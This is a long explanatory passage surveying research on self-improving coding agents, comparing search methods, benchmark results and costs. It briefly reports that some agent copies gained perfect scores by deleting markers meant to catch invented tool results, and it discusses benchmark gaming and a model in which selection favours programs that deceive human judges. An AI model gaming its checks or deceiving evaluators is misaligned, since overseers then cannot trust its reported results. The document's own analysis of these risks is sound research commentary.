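A greedy search always builds on the best result so far. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) presented one in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, shortly before the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared. Their system, SICA, also stores its earlier versions and can analyze their results, but the best version so far always makes the next edit.

SICA judges versions by cost and speed as well as by success. Each task has a utility:

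*utility = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)*

Neither of the last two parts can fall below zero, and the program halves the total if the agent runs out of time. A correct answer that costs $2 and takes two minutes scores 0.85: 0.5 for being correct, 0.20 for cost and 0.15 for time. Oddly, an agent that gave up at once, at no cost, would score 0.5, the same as one that answered correctly but spent $10 and took nearly five minutes.

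SICA began with a more elaborate agent than the Darwin Gödel Machine did. It had helper agents for coding and reasoning, and a separate model that checked the work every 30 seconds and could stop a stuck agent. Most of the system ran on the same Claude model. Over 15 iterations, SICA's score on 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to as high as 53%. Its most useful edits included a faster way to change files and a tool that finds where a piece of code is defined.

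The score rose unevenly, reaching 47% at iteration 9, falling to 27% at iteration 13, and climbing to 53% one iteration later. Robeyns and colleagues note that the five-minute limit held back the early versions, so much of the first improvement came from working faster and more cheaply. An agent with more time might have started well above 17%.

SICA barely improved at difficult mathematics and science questions. The agent often just passed these to o3-mini, which already did well on its own. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps hindered that model.

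They also observed that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. A run that began with a poor idea, such as a heavy focus on caching open files, tended to produce variations on it. An archive with many possible parents is meant to correct this weakness. Still, SICA's 53% shows that a greedy search doesn't have to stall at a low score. We can't tell from that score which method is better, because the two systems had different starting agents, time limits and tasks.

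### How general were the improvements?

Sakana AI calls the improvements "fundamental and broadly transferable". Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the best agent from each run a different model or benchmark, without evolving it further.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
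| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench improved in every test. It gained more with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model it had used while evolving. In the original harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older model, so the harness must have been limiting it. The agent also did almost as well on Polyglot as the one that had evolved there.

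The Polyglot agent, by contrast, gained only about one point with other models, or roughly three exercises out of 225, which could easily be chance. These gains are too small to show that the improvements generalize across models, although Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that they do.

One possible explanation is that the Polyglot search mostly fixed problems specific to o3-mini. In the original harness, o3-mini solved 14.2% of the exercises and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.0%. After the search, o3-mini solved 30.7%, close to Claude's original score. If o3-mini's failures came more from the tools than from the exercises, better tools would help it a great deal and Claude very little.

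Improvements carried over between programming languages more easily. When Zhang and colleagues ran a search on only the Python exercises, the resulting agent did about as well in the other languages as one that had evolved on all of them.

The changes may also be less general than they seem. The agents couldn't see the benchmark's hidden tests while they worked, but o1 could when it proposed changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might in principle score well by storing the answers in its code. They say they read the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this, and that the improvements often helped with other tasks and models.

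That is good evidence that the gains did not come from stored answers. None of the six changes listed above refers to a particular bug, and answers to SWE-bench tasks would not have helped on Polyglot, where the same agent doubled the original score.

But an agent can also adapt to what a benchmark rewards without storing any answers. The rule against changing only test files is an example. On SWE-bench, such a change can never fix the reported problem, so rejecting it makes sense. If a user asked the agent to write missing tests, however, the same rule would reject correct work. Even without access to the hidden tests, o1 might have proposed this rule, since the bug reports and failed attempts already show what kind of fix the benchmark requires.

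### What the agent could not edit

The agent could rewrite its whole harness, but it couldn't change the frozen model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The tests that scored it were also outside its code. This last restriction matters because, in a separate experiment, some copies got a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to catch them inventing tool results.

The diagnosis step was also fixed, and people had written its prompt specifically for coding agents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed how much the system depended on this prompt by trying the original Darwin Gödel Machine on two other jobs. One was predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and the other was designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Its median score over five runs was zero on both. After the researchers rewrote the diagnosis step by hand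 for each job, the medians rose to 0.59 and 0.35. Their own system, which lets the agent edit this step itself, did at least as well without the handwritten instructions.

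## Which copies should be allowed to have descendants?

A coding agent's score shows how well it fixes bugs today, but it is a weaker guide to how good its descendants will be. An agent may owe its high score to a prompt that suits the test tasks but gives later versions nothing to build on. Another may score modestly but have a reliable editing tool, which lets its children make changes other agents would botch. Luck also affects scores.

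Suppose two agents have had two children each, and the controlling program has tested all six on the same 60 tasks:

| | Parent | First child | Second child | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 24 | 24 | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Agent B | 24 | 33 | 36 | 93 of 180 (52%) |

A has the higher score, but B has the better record as a parent, because both of B's children are better than B while both of A's are worse than A. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents using only an agent's own score and its number of working children, so A would have nearly twice B's chance of becoming a parent again.

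### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that would favor B. The search is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Each agent in the archive has a clade, which at first contains only the agent itself.

The quantity they want to know is an agent's clade metaproductivity, the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Nobody can know this while the search is still running, so the program estimates it from the tests so far:

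*estimate = tests passed in the whole clade / tests taken in the whole clade*

This gives 43% for A and 52% for B. However, the estimate averages over agents that already exist, while the target is the best agent that will ever exist. An average underrates a parent with one excellent child and several bad ones. The system partly corrects for this by testing strong agents more often, which gives them more weight. If one agent in a clade has passed 40 of 60 tests and another has passed 2 of 10, the estimate is 42 out of 70, or 60%, whereas the plain average of their success rates is 43%.

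The program doesn't simply pick the clade with the highest estimate, because an estimate from a few tests may be badly wrong. It uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options whose payoffs are uncertain. For each agent, it draws a random number from this distribution:

*Beta(t × (1 + passes in the clade), t × (1 + failures in the clade))*

The beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1, centers close to the clade's success rate and narrows as the tests add up. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent, so an agent whose clade has had few tests still wins sometimes. The factor *t* is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1, when B's draw would beat A's about 94% of the time. Halfway through the budget, *t* is 2 and B would win about 99% of the time. The search therefore gives doubtful lineages a chance early on and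 concentrates on proven ones later. B's children also compete to be the next parent, each with a clade of its own.

### Testing or breeding

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new child as soon as it exists, on at least 10 tasks. A poor child uses up tests that could have gone to a more promising agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine treats breeding and testing as separate steps, and creates a new child only when

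*(tests so far)^0.6 ≥ number of agents in the archive*

Otherwise, it tests one agent on one more task. It picks that agent by Thompson sampling too, but uses the agent's own record instead of its clade's. An agent that fails its first nine tasks is therefore unlikely to get a tenth while others are doing better.

With 10 agents in the archive, the program needs 47 tests before it can add another, or about 5 per agent. With 50 agents it needs 679, or about 14 per agent. Early in the search it tries many ideas with little testing, and later it examines the survivors more thoroughly.

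Wang and colleagues also prove that a search that knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine under four conditions: only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget, and each self-modification uses one unit of it. In that setting, the machine only chooses between continuing from a parent and continuing from its child, and clade metaproductivity is the expected final score after each choice. The theorem is a good reason to aim for this quantity, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the estimates that a real search has to rely on.

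### Do clades predict better than scores?

After running the searches, Wang and colleagues compared each system's rating of an agent with the best score that the agent's descendants later reached. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, 0.44 for SICA (the greedy system) and 0.78 for the clade estimate. On Polyglot, the figures were 0.38, 0.27 and 0.63. For this comparison, they excluded the agent itself and the branch with its best descendant from the clade estimate, so that the estimate didn't include the score it was meant to predict.

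These figures give more weight to predictions with more tests behind them. Without that weighting, the clade estimate's lead almost disappears on SWE-bench (0.51 against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine) but becomes even larger on Polyglot. An agent's own score is therefore a weak guide to how well its descendants will perform. The clade's record is probably a better guide, but how much better is unclear.

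The three systems then started from the same agent and ran 800 tests each:

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. The saving in time is much larger, but a good part of it comes from keeping processors busy rather than from using clades. Breeding and testing are separate steps, so the program can start a new one whenever a processor becomes free. One side effect is that a new agent's early scores tend to be too high, because agents finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones. Many new agents passed their first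 ten tests and then did much worse, and the distortion faded only after about 50 tests.

A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised the score of an agent built on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. No human-designed agent with that model had a higher score on the public leaderboard. On 207 tasks that the search had never used, from a related benchmark called SWE-bench Lite, the agent's score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. SWE-agent, the leading human-designed system on that benchmark, solved 39.6% with the same model. That is a difference of one task, so the evolved agent did about as well on new tasks as the leading human-designed one.

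### Learning from other branches

In these searches each agent has one parent, so a useful discovery in one branch never reaches another. The Mendel Gödel Machine of Liu and colleagues keeps the clade rule for choosing parents and changes the evidence that the parent receives before it edits itself. It uses three kinds of edit:

- A clonal mutation starts from one failed attempt, as in the earlier systems.
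- A reaction-norm mutation compares the same agent's attempts at two tasks, to find a fault they have in common. Biologists use the term "reaction norm" for how one genotype turns out in different environments.
- A cross-lineage hybridization compares attempts at the same task by agents from two branches. The system edits an agent that failed the task. It doesn't paste in the other agent's code, so if that agent succeeded, the model has to work out what it did better and rebuild it.

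The program can compare two branches only if both have tried the same task, so it tests agents more often on tasks that another agent has already failed.

A second failure can make the fault easier to find. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the harness, any of which may be broken. Another failed task also depends on five parts, two of which it shares with the first. If one fault caused both failures, it must be in one of the two shared parts, and a random guess between them is right half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If the two failures have different causes, the comparison points to the wrong parts.

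With 200 tests and 24 new agents each, the Mendel version did better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, both began at 68.3%, and the Mendel version reached 78.3% while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%. On a similar set from Polyglot, they reached 93.2% and 77.9%. On harder software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the harness that the Mendel version evolved on Polyglot raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's harness lowered it to 13.3%.

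The ablations make the Polyglot gain harder to interpret. The system reached 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither, reached 77.9%. Each new kind of edit seems to have added almost nothing by itself, and the gain of about nine tasks appeared only when the search used both. The two may complement each other, but chance could also produce this pattern, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources allowed them few independent runs.

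### What the whole population can solve

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, breed from two parents at a time and let both learn from the pair's combined records. They rank possible parents by this formula:

*rank score = success rate × √novelty*

Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets that its four most similar relatives solve. An agent with a success rate of 50% and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20, so it ranks ahead of an agent with a success rate of 60% and a novelty of 0.09, which scores 0.18. With the same number of new agents, the method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

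Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, used this method as the baseline for a further change. In one group-evolution run, the agents together solved nine more of the 60 tasks than the best agent solved alone. They call the share of tasks that at least one agent has solved the population coverage. The gap between coverage and the best agent's score suggested to them that useful abilities were scattered across the population and never combined in one agent.

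Population-centered evolution chooses parents in the same way as group evolution, but before each edit, a model compares the available attempts at one task from across the population. It writes a short summary of how many agents succeeded or failed, a pattern that might explain the difference, and up to three files worth checking. A second model compares this summary with the parent's own code and proposes a change.

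In one case, the population had made 17 attempts at a bug in Django. Six fixed it, ten made no changes to the code, and one changed only the tests. Earlier versions had allowed more retries, but that hadn't reliably solved the problem. Using the summary, the second model found that the code that ends an attempt didn't check whether the agent had produced a fix. The child got that check and a limited number of extra tries.

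Both methods started from the same agent and ran for ten generations, with two children in each. The first three rows below are averages over two runs on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot. The last row is the selected agent's result on larger sets of 200 SWE-bench tasks and 225 Polyglot tasks.

| | SWE-bench: group | SWE-bench: population-centered | Polyglot: group | Polyglot: population-centered |
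|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent in the search (60 tasks) | 70.0% | 75.0% | 85.6% | 99.4% |
| Solved by at least one agent | 84.2% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 14.2 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.6 |
| Selected agent, larger set | 68.9% | 72.1% | 90.8% | 96.7% |

Coverage overstates how much ability is going unused. If 20 agents each have a 20% chance of solving a task, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will, even though none is better at it than the others. Yan and colleagues ran the best group-evolved Polyglot agent five times on the same 60 tasks. It averaged 92% but solved every task at least once. A single agent can therefore reach full coverage if it gets enough attempts, so part of the gap in the table is due to luck.

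The evidence for the improvement itself is stronger. On tasks not used in the search, the population-centered agent solved 160 of 165 Polyglot exercises, compared with 149 for the group-evolved agent. The difference on SWE-bench was smaller, at 102 against 98 of 140. When the second model received a separate summary of each agent's attempt, with no comparison across agents, the best Polyglot score was 93.3%. When it received counts or patterns from the whole population, the best score was at least 98.3%. Comparing agents seems to matter more than the amount of material, although each variant ran only once.

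Because both methods choose parents by the same rule, the difference must come from the edits. In the main group-evolution run on Polyglot, one early agent was a parent of 14 of the 16 later children, and the best of them solved 54 of 60 tasks. In one population-centered run, an early agent that solved only 42 tasks was a parent of all 16, and four of its children solved 59. So the choice of parent may matter less than the information a parent has when it edits itself.

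These runs also support breeding from agents with modest scores. In each population-centered run on Polyglot, the largest single-step gain was 17 to 19 tasks and came from a parent that scored below the population's median. But an agent that already solves 58 of 60 tasks can gain only two, so large gains have to come from lower-scoring parents.

### A mathematical model of lineages

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks what happens to such lineages over very many generations. In this model, the possible programs form an endless tree. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors, and nobody controls those probabilities. People control only fitness, which here means the computing power they give to a program's descendants. The tree grows in one direction, so no program ever appears twice, whereas a mutated letter of DNA can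 mutate back.

The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that without mutation, a population's mean fitness never falls, and each generation it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Suppose half of a population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 3. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean rises by 0.5. It rises because the fitter half leaves three times as many offspring and the offspring are identical to their parents.

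A program that designs its successor may produce something quite unlike itself, so Fisher's result doesn't apply. Harris gives a simple case in which each program designs exactly one successor, which is worse than the program that designed it. Fitness falls forever, and selection can't prevent this because there are never any alternatives to select from.

In the model, a program's lineage exponent determines its long-run success. Calculating it means averaging the fitness of the program's descendants in each generation, then taking the geometric mean of those averages over more and more generations. The geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root, is appropriate because each generation's growth multiplies the growth before it.

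Suppose one lineage has a fitness of 2.5 in every generation, while another alternates between 4 and 1. Both have an arithmetic mean of 2.5. If each starts at one unit, after ten generations the steady lineage has grown to 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500, and makes up about 90% of the population. The alternating lineage has grown to 4⁵, or 1,024, because its geometric mean is only 2.

A program's own fitness matters little in the long run. Suppose program C has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 2, while program D has fitness 1 and descendants with fitness 2.5. After one generation, C's lineage is three times as large as D's. By the sixth, D's lineage is larger, at 98 programs to 96, and C's share then shrinks toward zero. This is a theoretical counterpart to the choice between agents A and B, but the exponent measures how fast a lineage grows over unlimited time, while the Huxley-Gödel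 Machine is designed to find one good agent before its budget runs out.

### When fitness does rise

One condition Harris considers that would prevent a decline is that every program has at least a minimum chance, η (eta), of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. The geometric mean of fitness then can't stay below η times the best reachable value. If η is 10% and the best value is 20, that threshold is 2. This is a weak guarantee, and the population's average fitness may still rise and fall forever.

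A stronger condition, η-locking, does ensure convergence if fitness has an upper limit. It requires every program to have at least a chance η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces copies of itself. The population's average fitness then converges on the best reachable value, and almost all programs end up close to it.

When the search discovers a fitter program, locked copies preserve it from bad redesigns, and their advantage compounds over the generations. If 1% of a population is locked copies with fitness 2 and the rest has fitness 1.9, the locked copies become the majority after about 90 generations. An archive protects good versions in a similar way.

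The guarantee no longer holds if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so fit that its children outnumber all earlier programs, and most of those children may be useless. If this keeps happening, a large share of the population can repeatedly have zero fitness, even as average fitness reaches new highs.

In the model, programs don't communicate, respond to one another or adjust their designs to what people do. Its results concern the limit of infinitely many generations, while the searches described here created a few hundred agents at most. Its tree structure also excludes mixing between lineages. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, classifies the Darwin and Huxley machines as trees but the Mendel machine as a graph, because its new versions can draw on several lineages. Harris's theorems therefore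 don't cover the Mendel machine.

### Selection for deception

Fitness in the model is whatever gets a program more computing power, which may differ from what is useful to people. Harris considers a case in which people judge the programs and can be fooled, so a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from deceiving the judges. If η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, the population converges on programs that maximize both.

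Suppose capability can add up to 8 points to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. The most capable honest program has a fitness of 8, while an equally capable deceptive one has a fitness of 10. The deceptive lineage grows 25% faster, and after 20 generations it is about 87 times as large as the honest one. High capability doesn't protect against this, because the most capable programs can also gain from deception.

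Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgment to decide which programs reproduce. Programs might still cheat the tests, but selection would no longer specifically reward fooling people.

The result depends on the model's assumption that a program can combine any level of capability with any level of deception, and that the two evolve independently. The fittest program might not be the most deceptive one if deceiving people took effort away from real work, or if judges often caught deceptive programs and cut off their computing power. How strongly selection favors deception in practice therefore depends on how often judges notice it.

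## Does the search get better at searching?

The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine fixes more bugs than the agent the search started with, but that doesn't show that it is also better at improving itself. "Self-improving" can mean that an agent does its tasks better, that it produces better successors, or that successive gains come faster, and each claim needs a different experiment.

### What would show each kind of improvement

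Task performance is the easiest to test. Researchers give the original agent and the evolved one the same budget on held-out tasks, which played no part in choosing the survivors, and compare the scores. Scores from the search itself can't replace this test, because some copies survive by luck. Chen and colleagues, in their review of 114 studies, worked out how much luck alone can do. Suppose a program tests 99 changes that make no difference at all, and accepts one whenever its score beats the best so far. If the errors in the scores are random and independent, the first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original agent, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on:

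*expected number of accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2*

The program would report about four improvements, none of them real.

Finding out whether an agent produces better successors requires a swap test of the improver, the part of a system that decides on changes and writes them. Researchers give the early and evolved improvers the same starting agent and budget, then compare the agents they produce.

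A rising score doesn't prove that the search is getting better at searching, because the improver and the agent it works on change together. Suppose any improver would add 10 points to agent A but 80 to agent B, whose faults are easy to fix. If the early improver works on A and the evolved one works on B, the evolved one seems eight times as good even though it is no better. An improver can also get better while its gains shrink, because the agent already solves nearly everything.

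Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and claim that the improver itself got better. Only four ran a swap test with equal budgets. In one of the four, on MetaRSI, the evolved improver added 7.2 points to a copy of the starting system, compared with 4.9 for the original improver.

Other researchers compare a search whose improver evolves with one whose improver stays the same, like the Darwin Gödel Machine run in which the original agent made every edit. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) makes this comparison with agents that edit themselves using records of earlier edits instead of task scores. On 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks, agents using GPT-5.6 models averaged 76.2% with an evolving improver and 74.6% with a fixed one. With DeepSeek-V4 models, the averages were 86.7% and 83.8%. These gaps amount to two to four tasks. Even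 a large gap would show only that letting the improver change helps over a whole run. The two searches soon work on different agents, so the comparison doesn't show how a later improver would do with the agents an earlier one had to work on.

Showing that gains come faster would take a series of swap tests in which the improver's advantage keeps growing, with a full account of the resources used. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a system as achieving recursive gain if it helps to build a successor that needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next. Elapsed time is a poor measure of this. If the next gain takes twice as much work as the last but the developers have four times as many computers, it arrives in half the time.

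### Better at the tasks

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present AIDE², a system that evolves agents for AI research. They work at Weco AI, which built and tested AIDE².

AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a score to raise, such as the accuracy of a small model. It edits the code repeatedly until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one version. Its tasks include training machine-learning models, solving optimization problems like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. In the outer loop, another agent studies the research agent's own code and past results, then rewrites that agent's code.

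The research agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop grades the submission on hidden data. A rewrite replaces the current best version only if its average hidden grade is higher. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the outer loop rejected had a higher public score than the version they would have replaced.

In the eight-day main run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two further runs, the outer loop accepted two and four rewrites.

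Those counts are weak evidence by themselves. By the formula above, a search with no real gains would accept about four of 99 rewrites on average, and would accept seven or more about one time in ten. The formula is only a rough guide here, because many of the rejected rewrites clearly made the agent worse, and the outer loop averages several runs of each task.

Results on four benchmarks that the search did not use give much better evidence. ALE-Bench contains optimization problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains machine-learning research tasks. For WeatherBench 2, the agent had to improve the physics code of a weather-forecasting model, a kind of problem the search had never included. Version 47 was the best agent halfway through the run, and version 85 was the best at the end. Higher scores are better in every column.

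| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Version 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

Version 85 beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the human-built agent is less impressive. The two scored almost the same on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is about one standard error. The lead on ALE-Bench is large, but the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent there. The WeatherBench 2 comparison used a single task, which each agent tried three times, and the human-built agent's results varied widely.

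The starting agent always built on its best attempt so far and put the full history of its work into most of its prompts. Version 85 switches between five strategies and gives the model a short summary of that history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run on two of the benchmarks. It also gamed its scores less often on a separate set of tasks. One of its rules, meant to stop it from choosing attempts that scored well by luck, never changed a choice in the held-out runs, which suggests that the search can keep code that has no effect.

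AIDE² produced better research agents, but that doesn't make it better at improving them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that the same human-built agent ran the outer loop throughout the main run and proposed all 99 rewrites.

### Better at producing successors

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program that prompts a language model for several improvements to some code and returns the one with the best score. They then gave this improver its own code to improve. Its score was the average score of the solutions it produced for a test problem. The problem used the parity rules that random mutation fails to find, made noisy by giving some examples the wrong answer.

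With GPT-4, the improver's average score rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 rewrote the simple improver into various search methods, including genetic algorithms in which a language model writes the mutations. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. Some of GPT-3.5's strategies, such as replacing random pieces of text, did little harm to a short solution but ruined the improver's longer code.

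Zelikman and colleagues also compared one successful improver, after four rounds, with the original on five new problems, starting both from the same solutions. The evolved improver did better on all five, by between less than two percentage points on an assignment problem and 54 on a logic problem. This comes close to a swap test, but it covers only ordinary problems, and they note that an improver that is better at those isn't necessarily better at improving itself.

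*Hyperagents* (Zhang and colleagues, March 2026, revised in November) applies the idea to whole agents. A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains both the part that does the task and the improver that writes changes, so the improver can rewrite itself. The frozen model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of rounds stay outside the program. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents also stays outside it.

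Zhang and colleagues ran the system five times in each setting. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Another set of runs evolved agents for both paper prediction and robot rewards, on which the original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero. On held-out tasks, the median rose from 0 to 0.71 for papers and from 0.06 to 0.37 for robots. When the original improver made every change, the medians were only 0 for papers and 0.21 for robots.

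The rise from zero exaggerates the gain in reviewing papers. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, whereas flipping a coin would have been right about half the time. A more useful comparison is a reviewing agent that other researchers wrote by hand, which scored 0.63.

### The mathematics-grading test

Zhang and colleagues kept a fourth job in reserve to test the improvers themselves. An agent reads a proposed solution to a problem from a mathematics olympiad and gives it one of four grades. Its score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. For this test, each improver could create up to 50 new agents but could not change itself:

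*improvement@50 = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent*

A separate set of validation tasks determined which new agent counted as the best.

Zhang and colleagues took the evolved improvers from the five runs on papers and robots. From each run, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it the most, giving less weight to later generations. A child that scored 10 points higher than the hyperagent counted as 6 points, and a grandchild that scored 20 points higher counted as 7.2. This resembles judging an agent by its clade, but it uses the descendants' gains instead of their scores.

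In the first version of the experiment, the new job received the whole hyperagent. Chen and colleagues objected that this moved the task-solving part along with the improver, so the improver might not deserve the credit. The revised version tests the two parts separately:

| Part taken from the earlier runs | Improvement@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
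| Task-solving part only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Comparing "improver only" with "neither" is a swap test, since both began with the same task-solving code and had 50 attempts. The worst run with an evolved improver did far better than the best run with the original one. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine had a median improvement of zero, even after the researchers had adapted the system by hand to work on papers and robots. This is strong evidence that a search can produce a better improver, and that the improver can be useful for a job it has never done.

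It is less clear what the evolved improvers had learned. Here too, the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and the original improver usually failed to fix this in 50 attempts. The evolved improvers came from runs that had already dealt with the same fault in the paper-prediction job. Part of their advantage may have been knowing how to fix it, and the frozen model's ability to grade mathematics would then account for much of the score. An evolved improver could also call the model more times per attempt, so 50 attempts may not have used the same amount of compute for both.

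Zhang and colleagues give more credit to general habits. The evolved improvers tracked every version's scores and kept notes for later rounds. In one note, an improver recorded that version 55 predicted paper decisions most accurately but rejected too many papers, and that version 64 was better balanced, and suggested combining the two. Later notes recorded that the next attempt had gone too far the other way, accepting 94% of papers, and included a plan to correct this.

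### A discovered agent in charge of the search

The original improver in *Hyperagents* was crude, and its only instruction was to modify any part of the code. Srikanth and colleagues set a harder test for AIDE², where the early improver was the agent Weco's staff had spent two years developing. They call it the ignition test because they expect gains to accelerate only if a discovered agent runs the search better than the agent that discovered it.

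Six new searches of 50 steps each began with version 47 as the research agent to improve. In three, version 47 also ran the outer loop and rewrote its own successors. In the other three, the human-built agent ran the outer loop, as it had in the main run.

The average final grade was 0.780 when version 47 ran the search and 0.782 when the human-built agent did. Searches run by version 47 came close to their final grade after about 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for those run by the human-built agent. But grades varied from run to run, and three searches per agent were too few to tell whether either was better. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say only that version 47 was not obviously worse at the job.

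Both loops add noise. If the outer loop accepts a worse version because of a lucky grade, every later rewrite builds on that mistake. Running more searches would average out some of this noise, but Srikanth and colleagues considered that too expensive.

The final grades may also have had little room to differ. The main run ended at 0.778, and both groups finished within 0.004 of that. If the tasks or the frozen model make it hard to score much above 0.78, a better improver would reach that level sooner without finishing higher. Speed would then be more informative than the final grade, and version 47 looked better on speed.

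### Do the gains come faster?

Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents continue to evolve on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, with improvers that could now change themselves. Runs that began with hyperagents from the earlier experiments reached a median of 0.64, and runs that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved improvers had been far ahead in the 50-round test, where no improver could change itself. If that advantage had compounded, it should have grown in the longer test, but the new improvers nearly caught up.

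A limit on the scores could again hide some of the difference, but the scores still had some room to rise. A grader that other researchers had written by hand scored 0.67, and when Zhang and colleagues combined it with an evolved improver, the search raised this to 0.70. They regard the 200-round experiment as support for the possibility that improvements compound, but they write in their revised introduction that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

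AIDE² shows no acceleration either. The main run accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the last two took longer to find than the two before them. Most of the gains on the held-out benchmarks came by version 47, and version 85 scored slightly lower on two of the four. The same agent ran the outer loop throughout, so there was no particular reason to expect the gains to speed up.

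The improver may be getting better even when progress slows, because the easiest faults may already have been fixed. Only repeated swap tests could separate the two effects, and each generation of the improver would need a new set of searches. For AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues did not have the budget for enough searches to settle the question for even one generation.

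## What does the search cost, and does breeding beat plain sampling?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also report that testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, or $5.83 a task. We can estimate where the money went from these figures and the number of children that reached each stage of testing.

### Where the money went

Multiplying the attempts in each of the first two stages by $5.83 gives a rough breakdown:

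| Part of the run | Task attempts | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: 80 children, 10 tasks each | 800 | $4,700 |
| Second stage: 41 children, 50 tasks each | 2,050 | $12,000 |
| Third stage, diagnosing faults and writing edits | not given | $5,300 |
| Total | | $22,000 |

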